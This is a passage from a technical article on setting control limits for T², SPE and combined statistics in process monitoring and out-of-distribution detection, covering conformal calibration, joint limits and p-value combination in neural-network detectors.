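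The more important difference is that the two methods use different inputs. A function in the software of Eigenvector, a chemometrics company, computes the Jackson–Mudholkar limit from only the eigenvalues, the number of components and the confidence level. Because it doesn't use the residuals, it can't detect that they vary more than the theory predicts. The scaled chi-squared method uses the observed mean and variance of SPE, so it partly adapts to such a discrepancy. Arnese-Feffin and colleagues note that both methods assume normality, but they follow an earlier review by Qin in recommending the chi-squared method because it tolerates moderate violations better. They give the same advice for T², whose mean and variance can also be matched to a scaled chi-squared distribution.

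Moment matching gives a biased limit when the moments come from the fitting data. In the example, the T² values of the 100 fitting records have a mean of 1.98 and a standard deviation of about 1.94, which gives a limit of about 8.9. This is close to the beta limit and therefore too low for new inputs. The engineer can avoid the bias by computing the mean and variance from a calibration set. Doing so matters more for SPE, because neither SPE formula has a correction like the one in the F limit.

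Software settings can also change the limit. SAS computes both a lower and an upper limit for SPE and splits the chosen error rate between them. A 1% error rate therefore puts the upper limit at the 99.5th percentile, which in the example is 4.88 instead of 4.22. An unusually small residual does not indicate extrapolation, so for this purpose the whole 1% belongs at the upper end.

### Mean plus three standard deviations

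Ash and colleagues set the limit for T² at its mean over the training data plus three standard deviations. They wanted a limit that would also work with categorical variables, missing values and more variables than records, where the F formula doesn't apply. They describe this limit as simpler and more conservative, and report that it works well in practice.

The rule of setting limits three standard deviations on either side of the mean comes from charts of a single normally distributed measurement, where it flags 0.27% of normal values. T² is not normally distributed. For two normal variables with a known covariance matrix, T² has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, so the rule sets the upper limit at 8. The probability of a larger value is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%.

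The false alarm rate also depends on the number of variables p, because the rule sets the limit at p + 3√(2p).

| Variables | Limit | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 8.0 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 14.5 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 23.4 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 142.4 | 0.3% |

As p grows, the distribution of T² becomes more symmetrical, and the false-alarm rate falls towards the 0.13% expected for a normal distribution. The rule is conservative compared with a 5% limit for any number of variables, but with only a few variables it raises more false alarms than a 1% limit does.

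In the five-variable example, the rule gives a limit of about 7.8 for the T² of the two retained components. About 2.5% of new normal inputs would exceed this limit, partly because the mean and standard deviation come from the fitting data. For SPE, the rule gives a limit of 3.6, which about 1.7% of normal inputs would exceed.

The rule has one advantage over the formulas, which is that it bounds the false alarm rate for any distribution, provided that the mean and standard deviation are estimated well. By a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution has more than 10% of its values above its mean plus three standard deviations. But outliers in the reference data can still inflate the limit.

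### Density estimates

A kernel density estimate lets the engineer drop the normality assumption. It replaces each recorded value of the statistic with a small bell curve, called the kernel, and averages the curves. This kernel is unrelated to kernel PCA. The limit is the value with 99% of the area under the averaged curve to its left. *Structural Health Monitoring with Functional Data* (2024) sets the limits for T² and SPE this way.

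The method estimates the density of one number per record, however many variables the record has, so it avoids the difficulty of estimating density in many dimensions. It is least reliable in the tail. With 100 records, each bell curve holds 1% of the area, so a 99% limit depends almost entirely on the few largest values and the width of the curves.

Samuel and Cao compared density-based limits with limits that assume a normal distribution, using the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant and standard test for monitoring methods. They fitted PCA and kernel PCA to 500 samples of 33 variables from normal operation and set 99% limits. Each test run had 960 samples, with a fault starting at sample 160. An alarm was raised when either T² or SPE exceeded its limit for at least two consecutive samples.

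The density-based limits were usually lower and detected slightly more. The average detection rate over the 19 faults with listed results rose from 63.0% to 64.7% with PCA and from 65.8% to 66.6% with kernel PCA. The largest gain with kernel PCA was from 40% to 45%. These gains are weak evidence for the method, because lowering any limit increases detection.

In a second, more informative test, Samuel and Cao made the kernel in kernel PCA narrower. The limits that assumed normality then produced a false alarm rate of 8.13%, while the density-based limits produced no false alarms. The same happened when they kept 25 components instead of 17. So the limits that assumed normality were too high in one setting and too low in another, while the density-based limits adapted to both. The test was small, however. A rate of 8.13% matches 13 false alarms in the 160 samples before the fault, and seeing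 none in 160 samples is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%.

### Uncertainty about the kernel

That test also shows how strongly the false alarm rate of kernel PCA can depend on the kernel. Engineers usually choose the kernel's parameters once and then treat them as known. Duma, Jorry and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic multivariate statistical process control via kernel parameter uncertainty propagation*, treat them as uncertain instead:

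1. They find good starting values for the parameters, usually by training a model to separate normal from faulty data.
2. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random sampling method, to draw many other values that also fit the data.
3. For each draw, they refit kernel PCA and recompute T² and SPE for every input.
4. They plot the average of each statistic over the draws, with a band that shows how much the draws disagree.

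They tested this on 21 faults in the Tennessee Eastman process with two kinds of kernel, one with a single width for all variables and one with a separate width for each. The table gives averages over the faults.

| Kernel and chart | T²: false alarms | T²: detection | SPE: false alarms | SPE: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single width, fixed | 22% | 57% | 19% | 56% |
| Single width, averaged over draws | 1% | 46% | 0% | 68% |
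| Separate widths, fixed | 1% | 58% | 0% | 62% |
| Separate widths, averaged over draws | 1% | 58% | 0% | 62% |

With a single width, averaging nearly eliminated the false alarms. Many of the original false alarms came from three of the 21 cases, in which the fixed parameters caused an alarm on almost every normal sample. Averaging thus protected against a badly chosen kernel, but it had nothing left to improve when separate widths were used.

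Choosing a single width from normal data alone is simpler and may work as well. Duma and colleagues tested ten rules for doing this, such as setting the width to the median distance between records. They rated each method by the average of its detection rate and the share of normal samples it accepted. Seven of the ten rules scored 83% or 84%, compared with 79% for the averaged charts in the table. The bands around the statistics were narrow for normal samples and widened after a fault began, so they are more useful for judging how severe a detected fault is than for deciding where to put the limit.

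### Conformal limits

The most direct method is to sort the scores of a calibration set and use a high percentile as the limit. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn such rankings into guarantees, makes this exact for a finite number of records. For a new input with a given T² or SPE, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large) / (n + 1),

where n is the number of calibration inputs. If 3 of 199 calibration inputs have an SPE at least as large as the new one, p is 4/200, or 2%. The engineer would flag the input at a 5% false alarm rate but not at 1%.

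The guarantee holds because a normal new input is one more draw from the source of the calibration inputs, so its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of being among the top k is therefore k/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the scores. The 1 in the numerator of the p-value counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all the calibration inputs would have a p-value of zero, and the engineer could claim any false alarm rate, however low.

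An equivalent rule from *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (Burger, 2025) sets a fixed limit for a false alarm rate α at the calibration score whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Burger also proposes plotting the p-values on a chart with a single line at α, which operators can read without knowing how the detector works.

The method requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. The engineer must also fix the statistic before looking at the calibration scores, so the 100 records used for fitting in the five-variable example can't be used for calibration. The data don't have to be normally distributed, and even a poor statistic has the right false alarm rate, although it detects little.

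### How many calibration inputs are enough

With n calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 inputs. With exactly 99, the limit is the largest calibration score. Burger suggests a rate of 0.27% to imitate a traditional three-sigma chart. That rate requires at least 370 inputs.

Even then, the guarantee is only an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have drawn. Once the engineer has a particular set, the limit is fixed and has its own false alarm rate, which may be higher or lower than the target. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe how this realised rate varies. It follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where k is (n + 1)α rounded down. When (n + 1)α is a whole number, its mean is α and its standard deviation is

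√(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)).

The table applies this to a 1% target.

| Calibration inputs | Score used as the limit | Standard deviation of the realised rate | Chance that it exceeds 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Largest | 0.99 points | 22% |
| 499 | 5th largest | 0.44 points | 13% |
| 999 | 10th largest | 0.31 points | 7% |
| 9,999 | 100th largest | 0.10 points | Below 0.01% |

With 99 inputs, the standard deviation is as large as the target, and about one calibration set in 20 leads to a realised rate above 3%. Bates and colleagues point out that a rate above 1.5% is still quite possible with 1,600 inputs; the chance is about 3% by their formula.

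An engineer who will use one limit for years may prefer a guarantee about that limit. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) provides one using the binomial distribution. Suppose the engineer wants 95% confidence that the realised rate is at most 1%. If the limit is the largest calibration score, the realised rate exceeds 1% only when all n scores fall below the true 99th percentile. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. With 999 inputs, the engineer can use the fifth-largest score instead of the tenth-largest.

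The added confidence requires a higher limit, which reduces detection somewhat. With 299 inputs, the average false alarm rate is 0.33%, well below the 1% that the engineer was willing to accept. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values to make the guarantee hold for every possible threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% confidence, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, and the smallest possible one from 0.001 to about 0.005.

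Splitting the calibration data into groups makes the shortage worse. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, study models that stand in for slow engineering simulations. Users want a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft's surface, but some regions have few calibration points. A guarantee that holds on average over many calibration sets is then a poor guide to the estimate they get from one. The paper proposes a guarantee that applies to the single calibration set in hand and approaches the standard guarantee as the set grows. The same shortage arises when a factory sets a separate limit for each operating mode, since 1,000 calibration records spread evenly over ten modes leave 100 for each.

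Formulas that assume normality are therefore still useful when data are scarce. In the five-variable example, the F formula gives a 1% limit for T² without any calibration inputs. The engineer can check that limit against the available normal records, even if there are too few to set it.

Counting records can also overstate how much data there is. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) explains that the beta distribution may not hold when calibration scores depend on one another or when new inputs come from a shifted distribution. Factory readings taken a minute apart tend to be similar, so 999 readings from one day may carry no more information than a few dozen independent ones. The actual false alarm rate can then vary far more than the table indicates. Collecting calibration records from many days or batches reduces this problem.

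## Setting a joint limit for several statistics

If T² and SPE each have a 1% false alarm rate, the overall rate is higher than 1%, because a normal input can exceed either limit. If they are independent, the overall rate is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99%. With 11 independent scores at 1% each, the rate is 10.5%.

A joint control limit instead fixes the overall false alarm rate. Several rules can do this, but even at the same rate they can classify the same input differently, because each accepts a differently shaped region of the T²–SPE plane.

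The five-variable example shows the differences. It has 100 normal records and two retained components, and the 1% limits are 9.85 for T² and 4.22 for SPE (by the Jackson–Mudholkar formula). Point A, a new input, has a T² of 8 and an SPE of 3.5, which are both fairly high but within their limits. Point B, another new input, has a T² of 12, which exceeds the limit, and a low SPE of 0.3.

### Stricter separate limits

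The simplest remedy is to keep the separate limits and make each one stricter. For k statistics and an overall rate α, the Bonferroni correction gives each statistic a rate of α/k. It works because the probability that at least one of several events occurs can't exceed the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. The Šidák correction uses 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k), which is exact for independent statistics. For two statistics and an overall rate of 1%, Bonferroni gives 0.5% each and Šidák 0.501%, so the choice hardly matters.

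In the example, the limit for T² rises from 9.85 to 11.4 and the limit for SPE from 4.22 to 4.88. The accepted region is a rectangle. Point A lies inside it, and point B lies outside because it exceeds the T² limit.

If normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, their scores on different components are independent, and so are T² and SPE. Real data often have heavier tails, and an input with a high T² then tends to have a high SPE too. The Bonferroni correction still keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 1%, but it makes the limits stricter than necessary. If the two statistics always crossed their limits together, the overall rate would be only 0.5%.

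The rectangle is least effective near its corner, where an input can pass despite being almost at both limits. If the statistics are independent, only about one normal input in 40,000 exceeds both limits. The correction also requires more calibration data. A conformal limit at 1% needs at least 99 calibration inputs, two limits at 0.5% need 199, and 11 limits at 1%/11 need 1,099.

### The combined index

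Yue and Qin (2001), in *Reconstruction-based fault identification using a combined index*, replaced the two tests with one. Their index adds the two statistics after dividing each by its own limit:

c = T²/L_T + SPE/L_S.

Here L_T and L_S are the single limits, 9.85 and 4.22 in the example. An input exactly at both limits has an index of 2, and an input at one limit with nothing on the other has an index of 1. Neither value is the right cut-off, so the index needs a limit of its own. Vitale, Cocchi and colleagues (2023), in *Class modelling by soft independent modelling of class analogy*, give the formula, which matches the index to a scaled chi-squared variable in the same way as Box's approximation for SPE. With a retained components, and with θ₁ and θ₂ again standing for the sum of the omitted eigenvalues and the sum of their squares, the steps are:

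1. Compute the mean of the index, m = a/L_T + θ₁/L_S.
2. Compute half its variance, v = a/L_T² + θ₂/L_S².
3. Set g = v/m and h = m²/v.
4. Multiply g by the 99th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom.

In the example, m is 0.440 and v is 0.0420, so g is 0.095 and h is 4.6. The percentile is 14.4, so the limit is 0.095 × 14.4 = 1.37. Point A fails because its index, 8/9.85 + 3.5/4.22 = 1.64, is above the limit. Point B passes with an index of 1.29.

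The boundary of the accepted region is a straight line, which in the example is T² + 2.33 × SPE = 13.5. This region excludes the rectangle's corner but extends further along the axes. An input with no residual can have a T² of up to 13.5 before the index flags it.

The formula assumes Gaussian data and independent statistics. It also treats the eigenvalues as exact, so with few records the limit is somewhat too low for new inputs. The index is attractive in a factory because operators have only one chart to watch. Yue and Qin applied it to rapid thermal annealing, a heating step in chip-making. *Multiblock Principal Component Analysis Based on a Combined Index* (Cherry and Qin, 2006) describes a monitoring system built around the index for other steps in semiconductor manufacturing.

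### SIMCA and the full distance

Chemists developed their own joint rules to decide whether a sample matches its label. Soft independent modelling of class analogy (SIMCA), which Svante Wold introduced in 1976, fits a separate PCA model to each class of samples and accepts a new sample into every class whose model it fits, which may be one, several or none. Wold's first version tested only the residual. Later versions also use T². In these versions, T² is called the "score distance" and SPE the "orthogonal distance".

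Data-driven SIMCA, one of these versions, uses a weighted sum that Rodionova and colleagues call the full distance:

f = N_S × SPE/(mean of SPE) + N_T × T²/(mean of T²).

Each N is the number of degrees of freedom for its statistic, as in the degrees-of-freedom plot. If the two statistics are independent and follow scaled chi-squared distributions, f follows a chi-squared distribution with N_S + N_T degrees of freedom. The method gets its name from estimating the means and degrees of freedom from the observed distances rather than from the eigenvalues.

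The theoretical moments are enough for the example. T² has a mean of 2 and 2 degrees of freedom, and SPE has a mean of 1 and 2.63 degrees of freedom, so the full distance is T² + 2.63 × SPE. Its 1% limit is 14.4. Point A scores 17.2 and fails, while point B scores 12.8 and passes. The limit line is close to that of the combined index.

Software defaults can change these results. *R/ddsimca.R*, the code for this method in a chemometrics package, sets the false alarm rate to 5% unless the user changes it. That lowers the limit to 10.5, so point B fails too. The code also rounds the degrees of freedom to whole numbers by default. In the example, rounding 2.63 up to 3 changes both the weights and the limit, and raises the false alarm rate from 1% to about 1.2%.

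The full distance has a second, higher limit for cleaning the reference data. This outlier limit is the chi-squared percentile at probability (1 − γ)^(1/I), where I is the number of records and γ is the chance that at least one of I normal records exceeds the limit. With a γ of 1%, the limit is 24.9 for 100 records and about 35 for 10,000. Records between the two limits are "extreme" but belong in the reference data. A reference record at point A would be extreme, even though a new input there sets off an alarm.

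Another version, alternative SIMCA, squares the two ratios before adding them and accepts an input if

√((T²/L_T)² + (SPE/L_S)²) ≤ √2.

The boundary is an arc that passes through the corner where both statistics equal their limits. This rule accepts both A and B. Because its region contains the uncorrected rectangle and more, its false alarm rate in the example is well under 1%. The fixed cut-off of √2 doesn't depend on the distribution of the data, so the engineer can't use it to set an overall rate directly.

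Vitale and colleagues compared the versions on two datasets. One had near-infrared spectra of 20 samples of an Italian craft beer and 40 samples of other beers, and the other had 52 measurements on each of 3,035 bacterial cells of five shapes. They split the data into training and test sets 300 times. In the small beer dataset, most versions performed about equally well, but the separate limits and alternative SIMCA had the largest imbalance between accepting the right beer and rejecting the others when their SPE limit came from Box's approximation or the Jackson–Mudholkar formula. With thousands of cells, the versions differed less. How the limits were estimated therefore mattered at least as much as the shape of the region.

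### When the residual has many degrees of freedom

The two sums nearly agree in the five-variable example, but they can differ greatly for spectra. In the simulated tablet spectra of Rodionova and colleagues, the residual had about 185 degrees of freedom with five components. If T² has five degrees of freedom and the reference set is large enough to ignore estimation error, the 1% limit for T² alone is 15.1.

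When SPE is at its average, the full distance flags an input only if its T² exceeds 53. Among normal inputs, the SPE term of the sum has a standard deviation of 19 and the T² term only 3.2, so ordinary variation in the residual hides even a large T². The combined index instead divides each statistic by its limit, which gives T² far more weight. At the same SPE, it flags an input once T² exceeds 13.9.

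The combined index has the opposite weakness. With T² at its average, it doesn't flag an input until SPE is 74% above its mean. The full distance flags it at 26%, about the same as a separate limit for SPE. An engineer with spectral data should therefore calculate where each line meets the two axes before choosing one.

### A region from the joint density

The accepted region can also follow the joint density of T² and SPE among normal inputs, rather than being a rectangle or a triangle. The engineer estimates this density and accepts the part of the plane where it is highest, choosing the cut-off so that the region contains 99% of the normal inputs. A two-dimensional kernel density estimate doesn't assume a particular form for the distribution, and it adapts to any dependence between the two statistics.

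For Gaussian data, the result is close to the full distance. If we use the scaled chi-squared approximation for SPE, the density in the example is constant along the curves

T² + 2.63 × SPE − 0.63 × ln(SPE) = constant,

which is the formula for the full distance with an additional logarithm. The 1% limit is about 13.9. Point A scores 16.4 and fails, and point B scores 13.5 and just passes.

Because of the logarithm, an input with the same T² as point B but an SPE below about 0.06 would fail, although it fits the latent plane better than point B does. Very small residuals are rare among normal inputs, so the density there is low, but a small residual does not indicate extrapolation. The engineer should extend the accepted region down to both axes to prevent these false alarms.

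The kernel density estimate also needs a lot of data, because it is least reliable in the tail. The straight lines need only a mean and a variance for each statistic.

### Which mistakes matter

The table shows how each rule classifies the two points. Every rule is set to an overall rate of 1% except the arc, whose rate is lower.

| Rule | Boundary | Limit | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
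| Separate limits with Bonferroni | Rectangle | T² 11.4, SPE 4.88 | Accepts | Flags |
| Combined index | Straight line | 1.37 | Flags (1.64) | Accepts (1.29) |
| Full distance | Straight line | 14.4 | Flags (17.2) | Accepts (12.8) |
| Joint density | Curve | 13.9 | Flags (16.4) | Accepts (13.5) |
| Alternative SIMCA | Arc | 1.41 | Accepts (1.16) | Accepts (1.22) |

About 2% of normal inputs exceed point A's T² and about 2% exceed its SPE, but fewer than 0.05% exceed both. Only about 0.4% of normal inputs exceed point B's T², but most exceed its SPE, so its low SPE offsets its high T² in the sums.

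A sum is the natural choice when the danger is something slightly wrong in several ways, as a careful counterfeit of a medicine might be. Missing inputs like point A is then the worse mistake, and the chemist checking the medicine doesn't care which of the two distances exposed the counterfeit.

Failing to flag an input like point B is worse when one statistic matters on its own. In a regression on the two retained scores, the variance of the fitted value depends on T² and not on SPE, so point B's small residual does not reduce it. By the leverage formula, that variance is 44% higher at point B than at point A. A user who relies on such a prediction needs a separate limit for T². Separate limits also suit a plant where an extreme operating point and a broken sensor require different responses.

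An engineer who cares about both can divide the false alarm rate between two tests, giving 0.5% to the full distance and 0.5% to T² alone, which sets their limits at 16.1 and 11.4. Point A then fails the full-distance test and point B fails the T² test, and by Bonferroni's argument the overall rate is still at most 1%. However, this pair of tests is less sensitive to some other inputs. An input with a T² of 2 and an SPE of 5 passes both, although the Bonferroni rectangle, the combined index and the full distance at 1% would all flag it.

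### Combining evidence across a network's layers

A neural network can supply dozens or thousands of statistics for each input, on very different scales. Researchers usually put them on a common scale by converting each to a p-value, the share of normal inputs with a value at least as extreme. Two classical tests then combine the p-values.

Fisher's test adds their logarithms,

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_k),

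and for independent p-values compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Simes's test sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and flags the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most αi/k. With two statistics and a 1% rate, that means either p-value is at most 0.5% or both are at most 1%.

Fisher's test behaves like the sums. Its statistic is about 15 for point A and 12 for point B, with a limit of 13.3, so it flags only A. Simes's test flags only B, because its accepted region is the Bonferroni rectangle with a small piece missing at the corner. In general, Fisher's test works better when the evidence is spread over many statistics, and Simes's works better when it is concentrated in a few.

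Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, use both tests in one detector for image classifiers. A layer of such a network consists of channels, each of which responds to one kind of pattern at every position in the image. The detector, MaSF (Max-Simes-Fisher), works as follows:

1. Take the highest response of each channel over all positions.
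2. Compare it with the responses to training images of the predicted class. A very high or very low value gives a small p-value.
3. Combine the channels of each layer with Simes's test.
4. Combine the layers with Fisher's test.
5. Convert the result into a final p-value by comparing it with the results for held-out normal images.

In tests on 18 combinations of network, normal images and OOD images, with the false alarm rate set to 5%, MaSF detected 96.4% of OOD images on average and 83.7% in its worst case. A detector based on Gram matrices, which records how the channels of a layer vary together, averaged 94.9%, with a worst case of 80.4%. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, tuned without OOD images, averaged 86.1%, with a worst case of 41.9%.

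Using Simes' test within layers and Fisher's across them gave the 96.4%, while the reverse order gave 90.1%. Haroush and colleagues infer that an OOD image tends to disturb most layers, but perhaps only a few channels in each, or else that the channels are too strongly correlated for Fisher's test to be informative. Using several layers mattered much more than the choice of test, since the best single-layer version detected only 64.7%.

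The detector's statistics also took about 1/35 as long to compute as the Gram matrices, and its detection rate was still 95.2% when it used a random 10% of the channels.

MaSF's final p-value is valid when computed for the true class of a normal image, but the detector has to use the predicted class. If the classifier gets 5% of normal images wrong, the false alarm rate for a nominal 1% test could be almost 6%, because every misclassified image might set off an alarm. Many of these alarms are useful to a user who also wants to know about misclassified images. A user who wants only OOD alarms can compute a p-value for every class and use the largest, which restores the 1% guarantee.

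### Why dependence breaks Fisher's rule

Fisher's limit assumes that the p-values are independent, but they all come from the same input. An unusual but normal image may produce low p-values at many layers, and Fisher's test then counts the same evidence many times.

With two independent p-values, F has a mean of 4 and a variance of 8, and 1% of normal inputs exceed the limit of 13.3. In the extreme case where the two p-values are always equal, the mean is still 4 but the variance is 16, and 3.6% of normal inputs exceed the limit. With 11 p-values that are always equal, 16% exceed the corresponding 1% limit. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) describes the same pattern in medical statistics, where positive correlation leaves the mean of Fisher's statistic unchanged and makes its upper tail heavier.

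Brown's correction, from 1975, estimates the variance of F from normal inputs and fits a scaled chi-squared distribution to the mean and variance of F. For two p-values that are always equal, the correction gives the exact distribution, that of twice a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom. The limit rises from 13.3 to 18.4, and the false alarm rate returns to 1%. When the p-values are only partly dependent, the correction is approximate.

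Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues (2024), in *Combine and Conquer*, used Fisher's test with Brown's correction to combine 14 OOD detectors for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The combination averaged 89.8% AUROC over eight OOD collections, compared with 88.4% for the best single detector and 69.6% for the Mahalanobis distance. It beat all 14 single detectors on four of the collections and was at most 2.7 points behind the best one on the other four. The combination mainly protects against choosing a detector that fails badly on the OOD inputs that turn up.

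Brown's correction played no part in those AUROC figures. It moves the limit but doesn't change how the inputs rank.

### Guarantees under any dependence

Some rules control the false alarm rate without any estimate of the dependence, including Bonferroni and a rule that doubles the average of the p-values. *p-DkNN* (2022) uses the averaging rule across the layers of a network because the layers are expected to be strongly dependent. With two statistics, twice the average is the sum of the p-values, so at a 1% rate, an input whose SPE has a p-value above 1% would never be flagged, however large its T². The averaging rule therefore makes sense only for statistics that tend to flag the same inputs.

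Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, modify Simes's thresholds instead. They compute a conformal p-value for each of K scores, sort them and flag the input if, for any i, the i-th smallest is at most

αi/(C × K), where C = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K).

The sum of fractions accounts for any form of dependence between the statistics. The factor 1 + ε allows for random variation in the calibration set. If that set is large enough, the false alarm rate is at most α with a high probability that the user chooses. A smaller ε makes the detector more sensitive but requires a larger calibration set.

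This protection requires stricter thresholds. For two scores at a 1% rate, even with ε close to zero, the thresholds are 0.33% for the smaller p-value and 0.67% for the larger one, so both A and B would pass. With 11 scores and an ε of 1, C is about 6, so a single extreme score must be about six times as rare as under Bonferroni. The rule is more lenient than Bonferroni only when at least seven of the 11 scores are unusual together.

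The scores did often react together in the experiments by Magesh and colleagues. These experiments combined Mahalanobis distances and Gram-matrix deviations from four or five layers with the energy score, which measures the classifier's confidence. The normal images came from CIFAR-10, and 5,000 of them were used for calibration. The table gives the range of detection rates over four OOD collections at a 10% false alarm rate.

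| Method | ResNet-34 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, one layer | 83–91% | 83–93% |
| Gram deviations, summed over layers | 92–96% | 80–90% |
| Energy score | 73–81% | 42–97% |
| At least half of all scores above their limits | 81–91% | 81–84% |
| All scores, combined by sorted p-values | 97–98% | 95–98% |

The combination performed better and more consistently than any single score. Simple voting over the same scores brought no improvement, so how they were combined also mattered. Part of the improvement came from using more layers, since the combined Mahalanobis distances alone reached 93–96% with DenseNet.

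Adding scores can also lower the detection rate, because every additional score tightens the thresholds for all the others. With street numbers as the normal images, CIFAR-10 as the OOD images and DenseNet as the network, the Mahalanobis distances alone detected 97.6% of the OOD images. Adding the Gram deviations and the energy score, both much weaker on this task, lowered the rate to 95.2%.

Magesh and colleagues also give a simple argument against adding raw scores. Suppose two scores are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on normal inputs, and an OOD input raises one mean by 1 and lowers the other by 1. The distribution of their sum doesn't change, so a test on the sum detects OOD inputs no more often than it flags normal ones. But if both means rise by 1, the sum does better than separate tests.

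### Combining first and calibrating afterwards

The most practical remedy for dependence is to combine the statistics into one score and then set a limit on that score from held-out normal inputs. For T² and SPE, an engineer would:

1. Fit PCA to the reference data and fix the rule for combining the statistics, including any weights.
2. Compute both statistics for each calibration input and combine them.
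3. Set the limit from the ranking of the combined scores, as for a single statistic.

Each calibration input contributes its T² and SPE as a pair, so the combined scores already reflect the dependence between them. There is no need to model that dependence or assume a distribution. There is only one test, so it needs no correction for multiple testing, and 99 calibration inputs are enough for a 1% limit whether the score combines two statistics or 11.

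This method can fix the rate for a region of any shape. To get a rectangle, the engineer uses the larger of T²/L_T and SPE/L_S as the combined score, which Vitale and colleagues use for plotting. The engineer then uses the calibration scores to scale the rectangle until the overall rate is right. As with a single statistic, the engineer must choose the rule before looking at those scores.

MaSF's last step follows the same principle. Only the final comparison needs held-out data, so Haroush and colleagues could reuse the training images for the p-values of channels and layers. For the benchmark figures, however, they used training images throughout to match earlier work, so the guarantee does not apply to those figures. In a separate test, they set aside 800 images per class for the final step and checked the p-values on another 200. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they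 should be for normal images. The average detection rate over the test's 12 combinations was 98.1%, the same as with training images.

In *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, Reehorst and Schniter (2025) lower the threshold on the combined score's conformal p-value until the false alarm rate is at most α with a chosen probability. The adjusted p-values of Bates and colleagues also work for a combined score.

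Reehorst and Schniter also propose a combining rule that limits how far a good result on one score can cancel a bad result on another, which was the problem with the sums at point B. They convert each score to the scale of a standard normal distribution and add up the squares of the scores that point towards OOD. Scores that look in-distribution can offset these only slightly. With up to 24 scores from image networks, this rule had the highest average AUROC. Fisher's test and Stouffer's, which adds the converted scores, did almost as well. Bonferroni and Simes did much worse.

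The gain over CSI, an established detector trained to compare altered versions of images, was small. In tests of CIFAR-10 against four other collections, replacing CSI's original combining formula raised the average detection rate from 80.4% to 81.6% at a 5% false alarm rate.

Calibration corrects the false alarm rate but cannot recover detections lost because the statistics are dependent. Haroush and colleagues found stronger correlations between distant layers in DenseNet than in ResNet, which made Fisher's statistic more variable among normal images and raised its limit. They suggest this is why MaSF did worse than the Gram matrices in several DenseNet tests. Among the tests with CIFAR-100 as the normal images, the gap was widest for street numbers, of which MaSF detected 83.7% and the Gram matrices 89.3%. Grouping weakly correlated layers before combining them reduced the variability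 but improved detection only marginally.

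## Adding the model's own uncertainty

T² and SPE, whether used separately or in a joint rule, describe only the input, not how the prediction depends on it. If a model of concrete strength gives no weight to the colour of the sand, an unusual colour would raise T² or SPE without changing the prediction. Conversely, where strength changes abruptly with the recipe, a recipe may lie close to the training data by both measures while several models that fit those data equally well disagree about its strength. An uncertainty estimate from the model itself can reveal this second problem.

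### Noise and lack of data

Two batches of concrete made from the same recipe differ a little in strength. This randomness causes aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even if we knew the exact distribution of strengths for that recipe. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing that distribution. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that more examples of the same kind reduce only epistemic uncertainty, but that measuring another variable, such as mixing temperature, can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

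Extrapolation control needs the epistemic part of the model's uncertainty. A recipe with very variable results may be common in the training data, so noisy outcomes don't indicate extrapolation.

In linear regression, the expected squared error for a new measurement is σ² + σ²h, where σ² is the noise variance and h is the input's leverage. The first term is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. In Ash and colleagues' diabetes data, leverage averages about 0.04 over the training patients, so the epistemic term is about 4% of the total. For the impossible patient, whose leverage is 8.62, it is 90%. Leverage and T² rank inputs in the same order, so a chart of T² distance for a linear regression also ranks inputs by epistemic uncertainty.

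Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, show that a similar formula applies to several other models:

variance = α² fᵀ (FᵀF + ς²I)⁻¹ f.

Here f is the input's feature vector, F is the table of training features, ς² is a small constant that ensures the inverse exists, and α² is a scale fitted on held-out data. For a neural network, f can be the output of the last hidden layer. The formula then gives a regularised leverage in feature space, so an engineer who already monitors T² on all of these features gains little by adding it.

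For a network, however, the formula is only an approximation. It treats the features as fixed, although they are also learned during training, and it gives two inputs with the same features the same variance, even if the inputs are very different. As in linear regression, it also assumes that the fitted relation still holds at the new input.

### Confidence in a class

A classifier's softmax function turns its class scores into probabilities, and the highest probability serves as its confidence. Low confidence reflects doubt about which known class is right, and Li and colleagues show that this differs from doubt about whether the input is normal. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so low confidence is appropriate even though the images are normal. Confidence and similar measures separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

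OOD inputs can also receive high confidence. Li and colleagues tested a language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence followed from another. They set thresholds on its uncertainty measures to accept 95% of in-distribution sentence pairs, but these thresholds also accepted more than 92% of the pairs from each of two OOD datasets.

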